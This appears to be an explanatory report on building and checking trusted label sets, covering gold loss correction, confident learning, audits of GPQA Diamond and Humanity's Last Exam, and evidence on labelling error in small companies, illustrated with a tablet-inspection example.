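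A check in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) shows how many cases can be lost this way. Two people judged 30 answers that language models had given to questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to see whether an automatic scorer had marked them properly. They reached the same definite verdict on only 11 answers. The scorer agreed with all 11, but the other 19 remained undetermined. On school mathematics problems, the two people settled 26 of 30. The paper reports the undetermined cases and warns that the settled ones cannot represent them.

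The tablet maker could keep disputed photographs in the set, mark them "unresolved" and report a range. The model in the example would score 83% if it were wrong on all of them and 98% if it were right on all of them. If that range is too wide to be useful, the company needs better evidence about specks. It can count both answers as correct where either is acceptable. When glare hides the tablet, the right response may be to ask for another photograph.

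### Versions, and keeping the set out of training

The company will have to change the trusted set when it revises its rules or finds a mistake. Each version needs a record of its date, the guideline then in force, the individual labels and who gave them, and the reason for every change. Scores on different versions are not comparable, so the company should rescore its older models on the new version. Missing records can do damage. Högberg and colleagues cite a case in which undocumented processing had made a public collection of MRI scans artificially easy, and performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

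A model trained on the test photographs may simply memorise their labels. The same can happen if the training set contains near-duplicates of those photographs, such as another photograph of the same tablet or of a tablet chipped by the same faulty press. The company should therefore put each production batch entirely in training or entirely in testing.

Information also leaks when people use the test set to make choices. Suppose the company tests 20 models on the same 200 photographs, each model is really 90% accurate, and the models' mistakes are unrelated. The best will score about 94% by luck. The company can avoid this by using one part of the trusted set for training and tuning and leaving the rest unused until the final test.

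### Testing labellers openly and in secret

An organisation can also use a trusted set to test its labellers, but a short test is unreliable. If the tablet maker shows a new inspector 20 photographs and requires 18 correct answers, someone who is 90% accurate in the long run will fail about a third of the time, and someone who is 80% accurate will pass about a fifth of the time. With 100 photographs and a pass mark of 86, each of those chances falls to 7% or 8%.

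People may also take more care in a test than at the end of a shift. With hidden checks, the company mixes a few trusted photographs into each day's work and compares the inspector's labels with the trusted ones. An inspector who sees ten of these photographs a day will have labelled 100 after two working weeks. The checks should contain the usual share of defects, because an unusual number of broken tablets would give them away and might change how strictly the inspector judges.

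Hidden checks work best for catching lapses of attention. An inspector who disagrees with the trusted label on a faint speck may well be right. Only clear photographs therefore make fair checks, and they show little about how the inspector labels faint specks.

### From expert standards to an automated judge

An organisation can also use a trusted set to build an automated judge, a program that applies the experts' labels to new cases. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how the company Forum AI does this for AI-written answers about the news:

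1. Senior practitioners discuss real AI answers and explain what they look for. Across several fields, the company has spent several hundred hours on such interviews.
2. A small internal group turns the interviews into written standards and revises them until outside experts can apply them consistently.
3. Other experts label a golden set independently. A senior expert settles their disagreements, but if reasonable experts differ at a deep level, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.
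4. Engineers adjust the automated judge until it reproduces the experts' labels about as well as another expert would, or stops improving.
5. The team tests the judge on cases it did not use for the adjustments.

The standards stay fixed during step 4. Otherwise the team could gradually redefine the labels to suit the program.

Before experts join a panel, Forum AI has them work through some cases that already have scores and others that are ambiguous. It assesses how carefully they reason rather than whether they give the expected answer.

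The table shows results on the cases held back for testing. Two experts who had not helped to write the standards labelled each case.

| Question | Agreement between the experts (alpha) | Judge compared with final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Is the source state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way does it lean politically? | 0.65 | 0.79 |

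The team's target for alpha was 0.67, and only the type of source clearly met it. Political lean fell short, and the confidence intervals for state control and neutrality extend down to 0.52 and 0.60. The judge's F1 of 0.97 does not mean that it is more consistent than the experts, because F1 and alpha are different measures.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own scoring rules without expert guidance. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts about which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' rules. But the experts' own categories determined what counted as bad, and the agents had not seen them. The comparison therefore shows that a program has trouble reproducing a panel's definition without seeing it, but doesn't show whether the definition is good.

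Forum AI aims to reuse 65% of the questions it asks AI models from one round to the next, so that scores remain comparable, and to replace the rest as events move on. It publishes its standards but keeps its questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models for the test.

### Gold loss correction

Trusted labels can also help a model learn from a larger set of unreliable ones. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) proposed gold loss correction, which estimates how often each true label is recorded as each wrong one and corrects for these errors during training.

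The method starts by training a model on the untrusted labels, so that it learns to predict what an inspector would record. This model then makes predictions for the trusted photographs. Averaging them over all photographs with the same true label gives a table of error rates:

Ĉ_ij = (1 / |A_i|) × Σ p̂(recorded label = j | x), summed over every x in A_i

Here A_i is the set of trusted examples whose true label is i, |A_i| is the number of examples in that set, and p̂ is the first model's prediction. Ĉ_ij estimates the probability that an example whose true label is i is labelled j.

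A second model then trains on all the photographs. Suppose the table shows that inspectors record 30% of defective tablets as "accept" and 5% of good ones as "defect". For one photograph labelled "accept", the second model gives an 80% chance of a defect. Ordinary training would penalise it for giving the recorded label a probability of only 20%. Gold loss correction first converts the prediction into what an inspector would probably have written:

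P(recorded "accept") = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.43

The penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it falls from 1.61 to 0.84. In matrix notation, the program compares the recorded label with Ĉᵀg(x), where g(x) is the second model's prediction. Trusted photographs need no conversion, so the program compares their labels directly with g(x).

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method by corrupting the labels of standard datasets at eleven levels, from no corruption to the maximum. The table shows the approximate average error rate across those levels for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, when 5% of the training labels were trusted.

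| Training method | Wrong labels spread evenly | Each class mistaken for one other |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| All labels, no correction | 31.9% | 53.3% |
| Earlier correction that uses no trusted labels | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Gold loss correction | 9.0% | 6.6% |

When the mistakes were spread evenly, the earlier method did just as well without trusted labels. Trusted labels helped greatly when the mistakes were systematic, but raising their share from 5% to 25% reduced the error only from 6.6% to 6.1%.

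A small company should expect a smaller improvement, because most of the labels were wrong at nearly half of the corruption strengths tested, and the trusted 5% of CIFAR-10's training set amounts to 2,500 photographs. In another test, the wrong labels came from a poorly trained model that was right only 40% of the time. Gold loss correction reduced the error rate from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% of the labels trusted, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10% trusted.

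The method also applies the same error rates to all cases with the same true label. Suppose hairline cracks make up 30% of defects, and inspectors accept all of them but catch every other defect. Photographs of cracks then always carry the label "accept". According to the table, a good tablet gets that label 95% of the time and a defective one only 30%, so the second model learns to classify cracked tablets as good. Only the few trusted photographs that show a crack counteract this error.

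In 2018, Ren and colleagues published another method that uses trusted examples. In Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison, its average error on the systematic mistakes was 21.9%, against 6.6% for gold loss correction. Confident learning, introduced a year later, estimates a similar table of errors without any trusted labels.

### Confident learning and its false alarms

Confident learning flags labels that are probably wrong, so that people can check those first. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, usually four, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no model predicts the label of an example it was trained on. They then set each label's threshold to the average predicted probability of that label among the examples that carry it. If an example's predicted probability for a different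 label reaches that label's threshold, the algorithm counts the example as a probable error. When more than one label reaches its threshold, the algorithm chooses the most probable one.

Suppose photographs labelled "defect" get an average defect probability of 0.70 from the model, and photographs labelled "accept" get an average accept probability of 0.95. The algorithm uses these averages as thresholds. It flags an "accept" photograph with a defect probability of 0.75, which is above 0.70, but does not flag a "defect" photograph with an accept probability of 0.90, which is below 0.95. A simpler rule that flagged every photograph whose label differed from the model's most likely answer would flag both. Separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about one label than another.

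In one experiment, Northcutt and colleagues made 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 wrong. The algorithm found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It therefore flagged about 12,800 of the 50,000 training labels, of which 8,600 were wrong and 4,200 were correct. Removing the flagged photographs still raised the accuracy of a model trained on the rest from 78.4% to 91.1%.

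False alarms are more common when most of the labels are already right. The 2021 audit used the same algorithm on ten test sets, and the share of its flags that crowd workers confirmed varied widely.

| Test set | Labels flagged and checked | Confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% |
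| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% |

Some false alarms come from unusual examples. Northcutt and colleagues show a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a runway seen from an aeroplane's cockpit, both correctly labelled. In the 2019 experiments, a simple text model flagged sarcastic product reviews because it classified them by their words. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the labels flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match the errors people recognised. Deleting every flagged photograph would therefore remove many of the rare cases that are most useful for training a model.

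A flag can be useful even when the label is not wrong. Many of the flags on ImageNet's training set came from overlapping classes, such as "missile" and "projectile", and one kind of swimsuit appeared as two classes. Relabelling individual photographs would not have fixed these problems, because they came from the list of classes.

The algorithm misses errors that the model has learned to repeat, such as accepting hairline cracks. To estimate how many errors remain, the tablet maker must also check a random sample of unflagged labels. Suppose it reviews all 600 flagged labels and finds 300 errors, then checks 200 of the other 9,400 and finds 6. That 3% error rate implies about 280 errors among the unflagged labels, nearly as many as the algorithm found.

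### GPQA Diamond's filter

GPQA Diamond is a trusted subset of the GPQA question set, selected using agreement among experts. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the full set of 448 multiple-choice questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that a question entered the Diamond subset only if two other experts both answered it correctly and most skilled non-experts got it wrong, even with web access. That left 198 questions.

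Each half of the filter corrects a weakness in the other. Choosing questions that people get wrong tends to collect mistakes in the answer key, as ImageNet-Hard did with questions that models got wrong. Requiring two experts to reach the official answer removes most of those mistakes. But it also removes sound questions that are merely hard for experts. Across the full set, experts were right only 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. If two experts each have an independent 65% chance of answering a sound question correctly, the filter discards it 58% of the time.

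GPQA Diamond is therefore more trustworthy than the full set but easier for specialists. The experts who chose the questions scored 100% on them by design, so that score cannot be used as a benchmark for human ability. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because models had saturated it, scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart.

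### Correcting Humanity's Last Exam

Reviewers have found many more errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, audited samples of 200 questions and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 5 points either way. In biology, chemistry and health, the estimate was 18%, or 25% if a single reviewer's dissent counted as disagreement. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong, according to *HLE-Verified* (2026).

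The results of two checks of the physics questions differ even more. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had an official answer that was wrong or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 202 questions, including 98 where the official scoring had rejected a model's answer. It attributes 86 of those rejections to the test, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. The checks covered different selections of questions and may have used different criteria to distinguish faulty questions from difficult ones.

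The second check also shows how a correction can favour the model under test. If the scoring accepted the other 104 answers, the original score was 104 out of 202, or 51%. Dropping the 86 faulty questions and correcting the grader's 4 mistakes raises it to 108 out of 116, or 93%. But the audit concentrated on rejected answers, so a faulty question stays in if the model gave the same wrong answer as the key. Repairing questions is better than dropping them where possible. In a separate set of 50 physics questions, the same researchers found errors in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one.

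*HLE-Verified* reviewed the entire exam. It placed 668 questions in a "gold" group, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain, according to *ATLAS* (2026), which used the result to test a method for getting better answers from language models. Keeping the uncertain questions as a separate group lets other researchers work on them. However, *ATLAS* reports its score on only the first 100 gold questions, which are not a random sample of the exam and include none of the revised or uncertain questions.

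The exam's organisers have released several corrected versions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page records that in April 2025 they removed errors that the public had correctly reported and questions that a web search could easily answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page announces a September 2026 release of HLE-Rolling, which the organisers keep correcting with outside advice. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Since the corrections and replacements were made together, a change in a model's score could come from either.

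In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and a language model decides whether each answer matches the official one. The questions are not private, so developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Scores are also less precise because there are fewer questions. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the original 2,500 questions. Independent experts could assess how much the refinement helped by checking 300 randomly chosen HLE-Diamond questions. If they found no errors, the error rate would probably be below 1%.

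### Whose judgement a trusted set encodes

Careful checking makes a trusted set follow someone's judgement more exactly, so it matters whose judgement it is. GPQA Diamond relies on people with advanced training in three sciences. The writer of each question and two others from the same field agreed on the answer. In chemistry, their agreement is good evidence that the answer is correct, because experiments have tested much of what they learned.

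Humanity's Last Exam drew on a wider group. Epoch AI counts nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. They competed for a $500,000 prize pool by writing questions that AI models would get wrong. This kind of competition can also reward questions with incorrect reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly will be marked wrong.

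Forum AI's judge depends more on which experts are chosen, because no experiment can establish whether a news answer is neutral. The company recruits experts with different outlooks and has a bipartisan advisory board, but its test of political lean covers only the American left and right. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels. Högberg and colleagues mention a similar admission from researchers who used 40 contractors to adapt GPT-3, an early large language model, to people's preferences. The researchers warned that the contractors did not represent everyone their models would affect.

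The tablet maker faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Its quality manager may accept faint specks because customers rarely complain about them, while a pharmacist may reject them as possible contamination. If both label the trusted photographs separately, the company can score its models against each set of labels and check whether the same model scores best on both.

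## What is known about labelling error in small companies

The tablet maker may want to know whether having about 8% of its labels wrong is normal for a company of its size. To find out, researchers would have to draw random samples of finished labels from many small and large companies, and have qualified people relabel the same cases under each company's own guideline without seeing the first labels. They would also have to compare companies with similar tasks, since a small firm that inspects tablets and a large one that labels road scenes differ in more than size.

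Nobody seems to have published a study that rechecks samples of labels from small and large companies and compares their error rates. Suppose error rates average 10% and vary between companies of the same size with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and researchers check 200 labels at each company. They would need about 29 small and 29 large companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the two groups. Checking those 11,600 labels would take about 130 hours at 40 seconds each. It would probably be harder to find 58 companies that will let outsiders count their mistakes, and checkers who know each company's products.

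*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a public collection of 400,000 labelled documents, reports that software could not replace the checkers because the usual error-detection programs work only when wrong labels are rare. The boundaries between this collection's categories were never specified, so the same mistakes recur in the training and test data. A model trained on these labels learns the mistakes and assigns them high confidence. A small company whose labelling guideline is one sentence may well have the same problem.

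### Surveys and factory figures

Official surveys do not measure labelling error in small companies. In late 2024, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries about how they use generative AI and what it means for their staff.

Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine-learning products. A third named incorrect values as a challenge. This does not measure how often labels are wrong, because a team with one wrong value in 10,000 could give the same answer as a team with one in five, and the values include all kinds of data, not just labels. Half of the respondents said they verified data for accuracy, but this includes checks of number ranges and formats, which would not catch a wrong label such as "accept" on a chipped tablet. The researchers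 also warn that small organisations may be underrepresented, since 29.5% of the respondents worked at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

Surveys by companies that sell labelling are weaker evidence. Dataconomy's *Why 96% of enterprises face AI training data issues* (2019) reports on a survey by Alegion, a data-labelling company. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said they were trying to label data themselves, and fewer than 4% reported no problems with training data. The article recommends considering outside providers for labelling, the service Alegion sold.

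Some industrial projects have checked their labels a second time. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) describes a collection of photographs of used machine parts, such as gear wheels, labelled "OK" or "not OK". The researchers first rechecked the photographs that a model had got wrong, then borderline ones that both people and models find hard. These were the photographs most likely to be mislabelled, so the share of labels the researchers changed would not be an error rate for the whole collection.

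An outside company labelled the images in *Cracks in the Foundation*, a dataset of damage to civil structures. The dataset's team checked the labels and sent back batches with too many mistakes. This led to 47,795 corrections on 2,922 images, or about 16 per image. That average is not an error rate, because it covers only images that somebody relabelled or corrected, and one image can contain many defects.

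*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) covers inspection research with two manufacturers, Philips and the Portuguese firm Iber-Oleff. In its experiments, people labelled less accurately over time, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. Short labelling sessions therefore seem sensible at a company of any size, but the finding does not establish a typical error rate for small companies.

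Better figures may already exist inside factories. Car-parts suppliers commonly test their inspectors on a set of parts that an expert has already judged good or bad, and count how many bad parts the inspectors miss and how many good ones they reject. Collecting these results from suppliers of different sizes would come close to the missing study, though each result would depend on the expert being right.

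### What people in companies report

Most research on labelling in companies consists of interviews. These can show which problems people run into and what they do about them, but interviewees can't report mistakes that nobody has noticed.

*Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) provides the most direct evidence about small companies. Seven of its 17 interviewees were connected with organisations in the lowest of four resource bands, where companies generally had fewer than 15 employees. Six of these organisations were startups and the other was a city's analytics office.

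Companies in Hopkins and Booth's study commonly found that even domain experts labelled data inconsistently. Four had developed what Hopkins and Booth call complex routines for building consensus. Two of these were startups in the lowest size band, one in medical diagnostics and one in pet care, so a very small company can run such a routine. Hopkins and Booth do not describe the routines or measure whether they reduced errors.

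Six interviewees reported relying on a subset of data they trusted, though nobody had necessarily labelled it with extra care. One shopping startup limited its recommendations to a few familiar brands because the records for other brands were messy and too expensive to clean. A company can't use data it chose for looking clean to estimate how many errors the rest contains.

Record-keeping was also weak. Staff shared what they had learned about their data mostly by talking to each other, and only the city's analytics office described efforts to write it down. The pet-care startup kept every version of its data and models, but said it could afford this only because it had free credit from Google's cloud service. If the tablet maker's inspectors agree on how to label specks only in conversation and one of them later leaves, the next inspector may label them differently.

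Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations, including five startups, 11 mid-size technology companies and six big ones. They found that smaller organisations and newcomers to machine learning struggled more with cooperation between teams in general, not with labelling specifically. One interviewee said that different labelling companies, given the same unclear specification, disagreed widely. So a small company that pays others to label its data still has to write clear rules.

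In one of the 28 organisations, which resembled the tablet maker, a small team was developing a quality-control system for its own production process and had hired another company's data scientists to build the model. One interviewee said they spent a lot of time persuading the team that data quality mattered. Product experts may not realise how inconsistent labels affect a model.

For *Data Labeling*, Fredriksson, Mattos and colleagues (2020) interviewed data scientists at two companies. They found problems including unclear responsibility for labelling and the lack of a systematic approach. Small firms could plausibly have both problems, but two companies are too few to show whether size makes a difference.

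Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people working on high-stakes AI projects in India, Africa and the US. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with data causes further problems later. This shows that data problems are common, but not how many labels were wrong.

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts at six companies and four research institutes about labelling for automated driving. They started with 64 candidate types of error and dropped those that came up three times or fewer, leaving 18, ranging from wrong labels to ambiguous instructions. The list therefore reflects how often experts mention a problem, which may differ from how often it occurs. Fatigue, for example, is not on the list, although the paper describes it as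 significant in practice and the inspection research with Philips linked it to falling accuracy.

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, by Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, combined 50 studies with more than 4,758 participants, but all 50 relied on interviews or surveys, so combining them does not produce an error rate. The meta-summary also excluded studies that questioned only non-technical people, such as domain experts, so the people who label specialist data are probably poorly represented.

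The table compares the main sources by whether they include small companies and whether anyone checked the labels.

| Source | Method | Small companies | Labels checked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Survey of over 5,000 firms | All small or medium-sized | No |
| Hopkins and Booth | 17 interviews | Six startups in the lowest resource band | No |
| Nahar and colleagues (2022) | 45 interviewees | Five startups among 28 organisations | No |
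| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Survey of 185 people | Some, probably too few | No |
| Fredriksson and colleagues | Interviews at two companies | Too few companies to compare | No |
| Saeeda and colleagues | 20 interviewees | Company sizes not given | No |
| *Cracks in the Foundation* | Review of an outside company's labels | Company size not given | Yes, but no overall error rate |
| *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* | Review by researchers | No comparison of companies | Yes, but only difficult cases |

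### Ng's steel plant and pills

Andrew Ng argues that consistent labels matter most in small datasets. In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021), he describes a steel plant that wanted software to recognise 39 types of defect. The plant had reached 76% accuracy and wanted 90%. Several teams spent months adjusting the model without improvement. An engineer from Ng's company, Landing AI, then used one of its tools to work on the data, and accuracy rose above 90% in about two weeks.

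Ng's example of a problem in the data is the labelling of lubricant specks on the steel. About 30 of the roughly 10,000 images showed specks, and two labellers drew rectangles around them in different ways, both of which Ng considers reasonable. The engineer asked one labeller to adopt the other's way, which fixed an inconsistency that the other teams had not noticed.

These rectangles cannot explain most of the gain. If accuracy means the share of images the model gets right, and the test images resembled the rest, 30 images in 10,000 account for at most 0.3 percentage points. If the plant averaged accuracy over the 39 types of defect, one type accounts for at most 2.6 points. Accuracy rose by more than 14 points, so the engineer must have changed a lot more. Ng does not list the other changes or explain how the plant measured accuracy. If the engineer also corrected labels in the test set,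 the score could have risen without any improvement in the model.

Ng uses the pill example to illustrate a method and reports no gain from it. Ng supposes that labellers have marked photographs of scratched pills as acceptable or defective, and that their labels switch back and forth as the scratches get longer. Ng proposes sorting the photographs by scratch length, choosing a cut-off such as 2.5 mm, and relabelling them to match.

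The tablet maker could easily copy this procedure, but choosing the cut-off takes more care than Ng suggests. Ng's remark that almost any standard is usually better than none may be true for a model that has to learn the rule, but a cut-off of 2.5 mm is right for the company only if a tablet with a 2 mm scratch is fit to sell.

In MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'*, Ng gives another example, in which well-trained people disagree about whether a pill is "chipped" or "scratched". If the pill maker rejects both kinds of damage, it can avoid the disagreement by using a single label. A company that wants to trace the damage to a faulty machine may need separate labels.

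Ng has a commercial interest in these examples. He was the founder and CEO of Landing AI, which was building software for people without coding skills to develop AI systems, according to *Deep learning pioneer Andrew Ng says companies should get 'data-centric'* (Kahn, 2022). The article names Foxconn, Denso and Stanley Black & Decker as customers, all large manufacturers. The steel story may well be true, but companies tend to publicise their successes, and Ng does not mention how many plants tried the same approach without a comparable gain.

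### A startup whose labellers owned the dataset

One mid-stage startup instead put its labellers, called data managers, in charge of the whole dataset, according to an engineer who joined it in 2022. They worked with product advisers to decide what the labels should be, labelled the data, trained the model and studied its mistakes to decide what to label next. Labelling and reviewing took up perhaps 40% of their time. The lead data manager had no background in machine learning.

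The data managers deliberately kept the dataset small because they would have to check each extra example, and relabel it if a definition changed. They used the model's predictions to see which kinds of examples it already handled well, and avoided adding more of them.

The startup also tried having outside experts with little connection to the project set up its processes. According to the engineer, this consistently caused churn and poor results, while regular reviews by the people doing the work gave the most consistent results. But in Ng's story, an outsider solved a problem that no one else could. The two accounts are compatible if outsiders are good at spotting a particular conflict in the labels but bad at designing daily routines for work they don't do, though two anecdotes are not enough to establish that.

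The engineer gives no error rates and helped to build the software that the data managers used, so is not a neutral observer. The data managers also judged the model largely by looking at its output every day, and the engineer regards formal measurements as secondary. This makes it hard to detect a mistake that a data manager makes both when labelling and when judging the model. If a data manager at the tablet maker wrongly thought hairline cracks were harmless, they would label cracked tablets "accept" and then approve a model that accepted them.

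### Why small companies might do worse or better

A small company may have only one or two people who can label its data. If one expert labels every case, writes the rules and reviews the results, nobody is likely to notice that expert's mistakes. With one label per case and no audit, the company can't tell whether its labels are consistent.

Tight budgets make this worse. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports further findings from the automated-driving interviews. Cutting manual review by half let wrong labels through in the unchecked data. A data scientist at a supplier of safety software said that fixing errors caused by a tight budget had cost three times as much as labelling the data properly would have. This is one person's figure from an industry with unusually complicated data, but a small company has less money for such repairs.

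On the other hand, labellers in a small company are often close to the product. In the automated-driving interviews, instructions from carmakers could reach the labellers incomplete or altered, and some labellers said they could do better work if they knew what the data was for. The tablet maker's inspectors know what their labels are for, and they can ask the quality manager about a strange stain the same day.

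A small dataset is also easier to review. At 40 seconds a photograph, one person can look through 2,000 photographs in about 22 hours. At the same speed, 10 million would take more than 100,000 hours, so a company with that many has to rely on samples and software.

Small companies may label data more consistently than large ones because they have fewer people to coordinate and fewer chances for instructions to get lost. They also have fewer people who might notice a mistake that everyone else makes, so a study that measured only agreement could make small companies look better even if more of their labels were wrong.

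### How to spend 30 hours on labelling

Suppose the tablet maker can spend 30 person-hours on labelling, and each label takes 40 seconds. If it spends all the time on single labels, it gets 2,700 labelled photographs. Alternatively, it could divide the time like this:

| Use of time | Labels | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pilot photographs, three labels each | 300 | 3.3 |
| 200 trusted photographs, three labels each | 600 | 6.7 |
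| Discussing disagreements and writing rules | – | 6.0 |
| 1,260 other photographs, one label each | 1,260 | 14.0 |
| Total | 2,160 | 30.0 |

To compare the plans fairly, the company should set aside 200 of the 2,700 photographs for testing, which leaves 2,500 for training. The divided plan leaves 1,260, not counting the pilot photographs.

If mistakes are random, the larger training set is usually better. At an error rate of 8%, the 2,500 labels are worth about 2,500 × (1 − 2 × 0.08)² = 1,760 correct ones, so they are worth more than the 1,260 labels even if the new rules prevent every mistake. The divided plan can produce the better training set only if more than about 14% of the single labels would have been randomly wrong.

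Extra labels help much less when mistakes follow a pattern. If the inspectors accept most specked tablets but the quality manager wants them rejected, the model will learn the wrong rule whether it trains on 1,260 or 2,500 photographs. Systematic mistakes also did more damage than random ones in Khan and Misri's experiment. The divided plan is better then, provided the discussion reveals the problem. It probably will if the inspectors disagree about specks or the quality manager takes part, but it won't reveal a hairline crack that everyone overlooks.

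The trusted photographs are also a fairer test of the model. If each photograph has three labels and the mistakes are independent, the majority label is wrong on about 1.8% of photographs, so a perfect model would score about 98% instead of 92%. But 200 photographs may be too few to measure how often the model misses defects. If 5% of tablets are defective, a random sample of 200 includes about ten defective ones, and the company would need to add more photographs of defective tablets.

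When the rules are already clear, the company can skip the pilot and the discussion but keep the trusted photographs. This leaves time for 2,100 single labels, only 400 fewer than the 2,500 training labels in the simplest plan. Single labels alone make sense for a quick prototype, for instance to test whether the camera shows defects clearly enough for a model to learn anything.

The pilot, the trusted photographs and the discussion take 16 hours, however many other photographs the company labels. That is more than half of a 30-hour budget but about 5% of a 300-hour one, which gives small companies a stronger reason to skip these steps. Faster labelling reduces the share of the budget they take. At five seconds a label, 30 hours would be enough for 21,600 single labels, and the divided plan would leave time for 16,380.

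Before choosing a plan, the tablet maker can have two inspectors each label the same 50 photographs as a test, which takes a little over an hour of combined work. If they disagree on fewer than about 12, and the disagreements have nothing in common, more single labels will probably help the model more than a new rule. If they disagree on only five photographs but all five show specks, the company should write the speck rule first.
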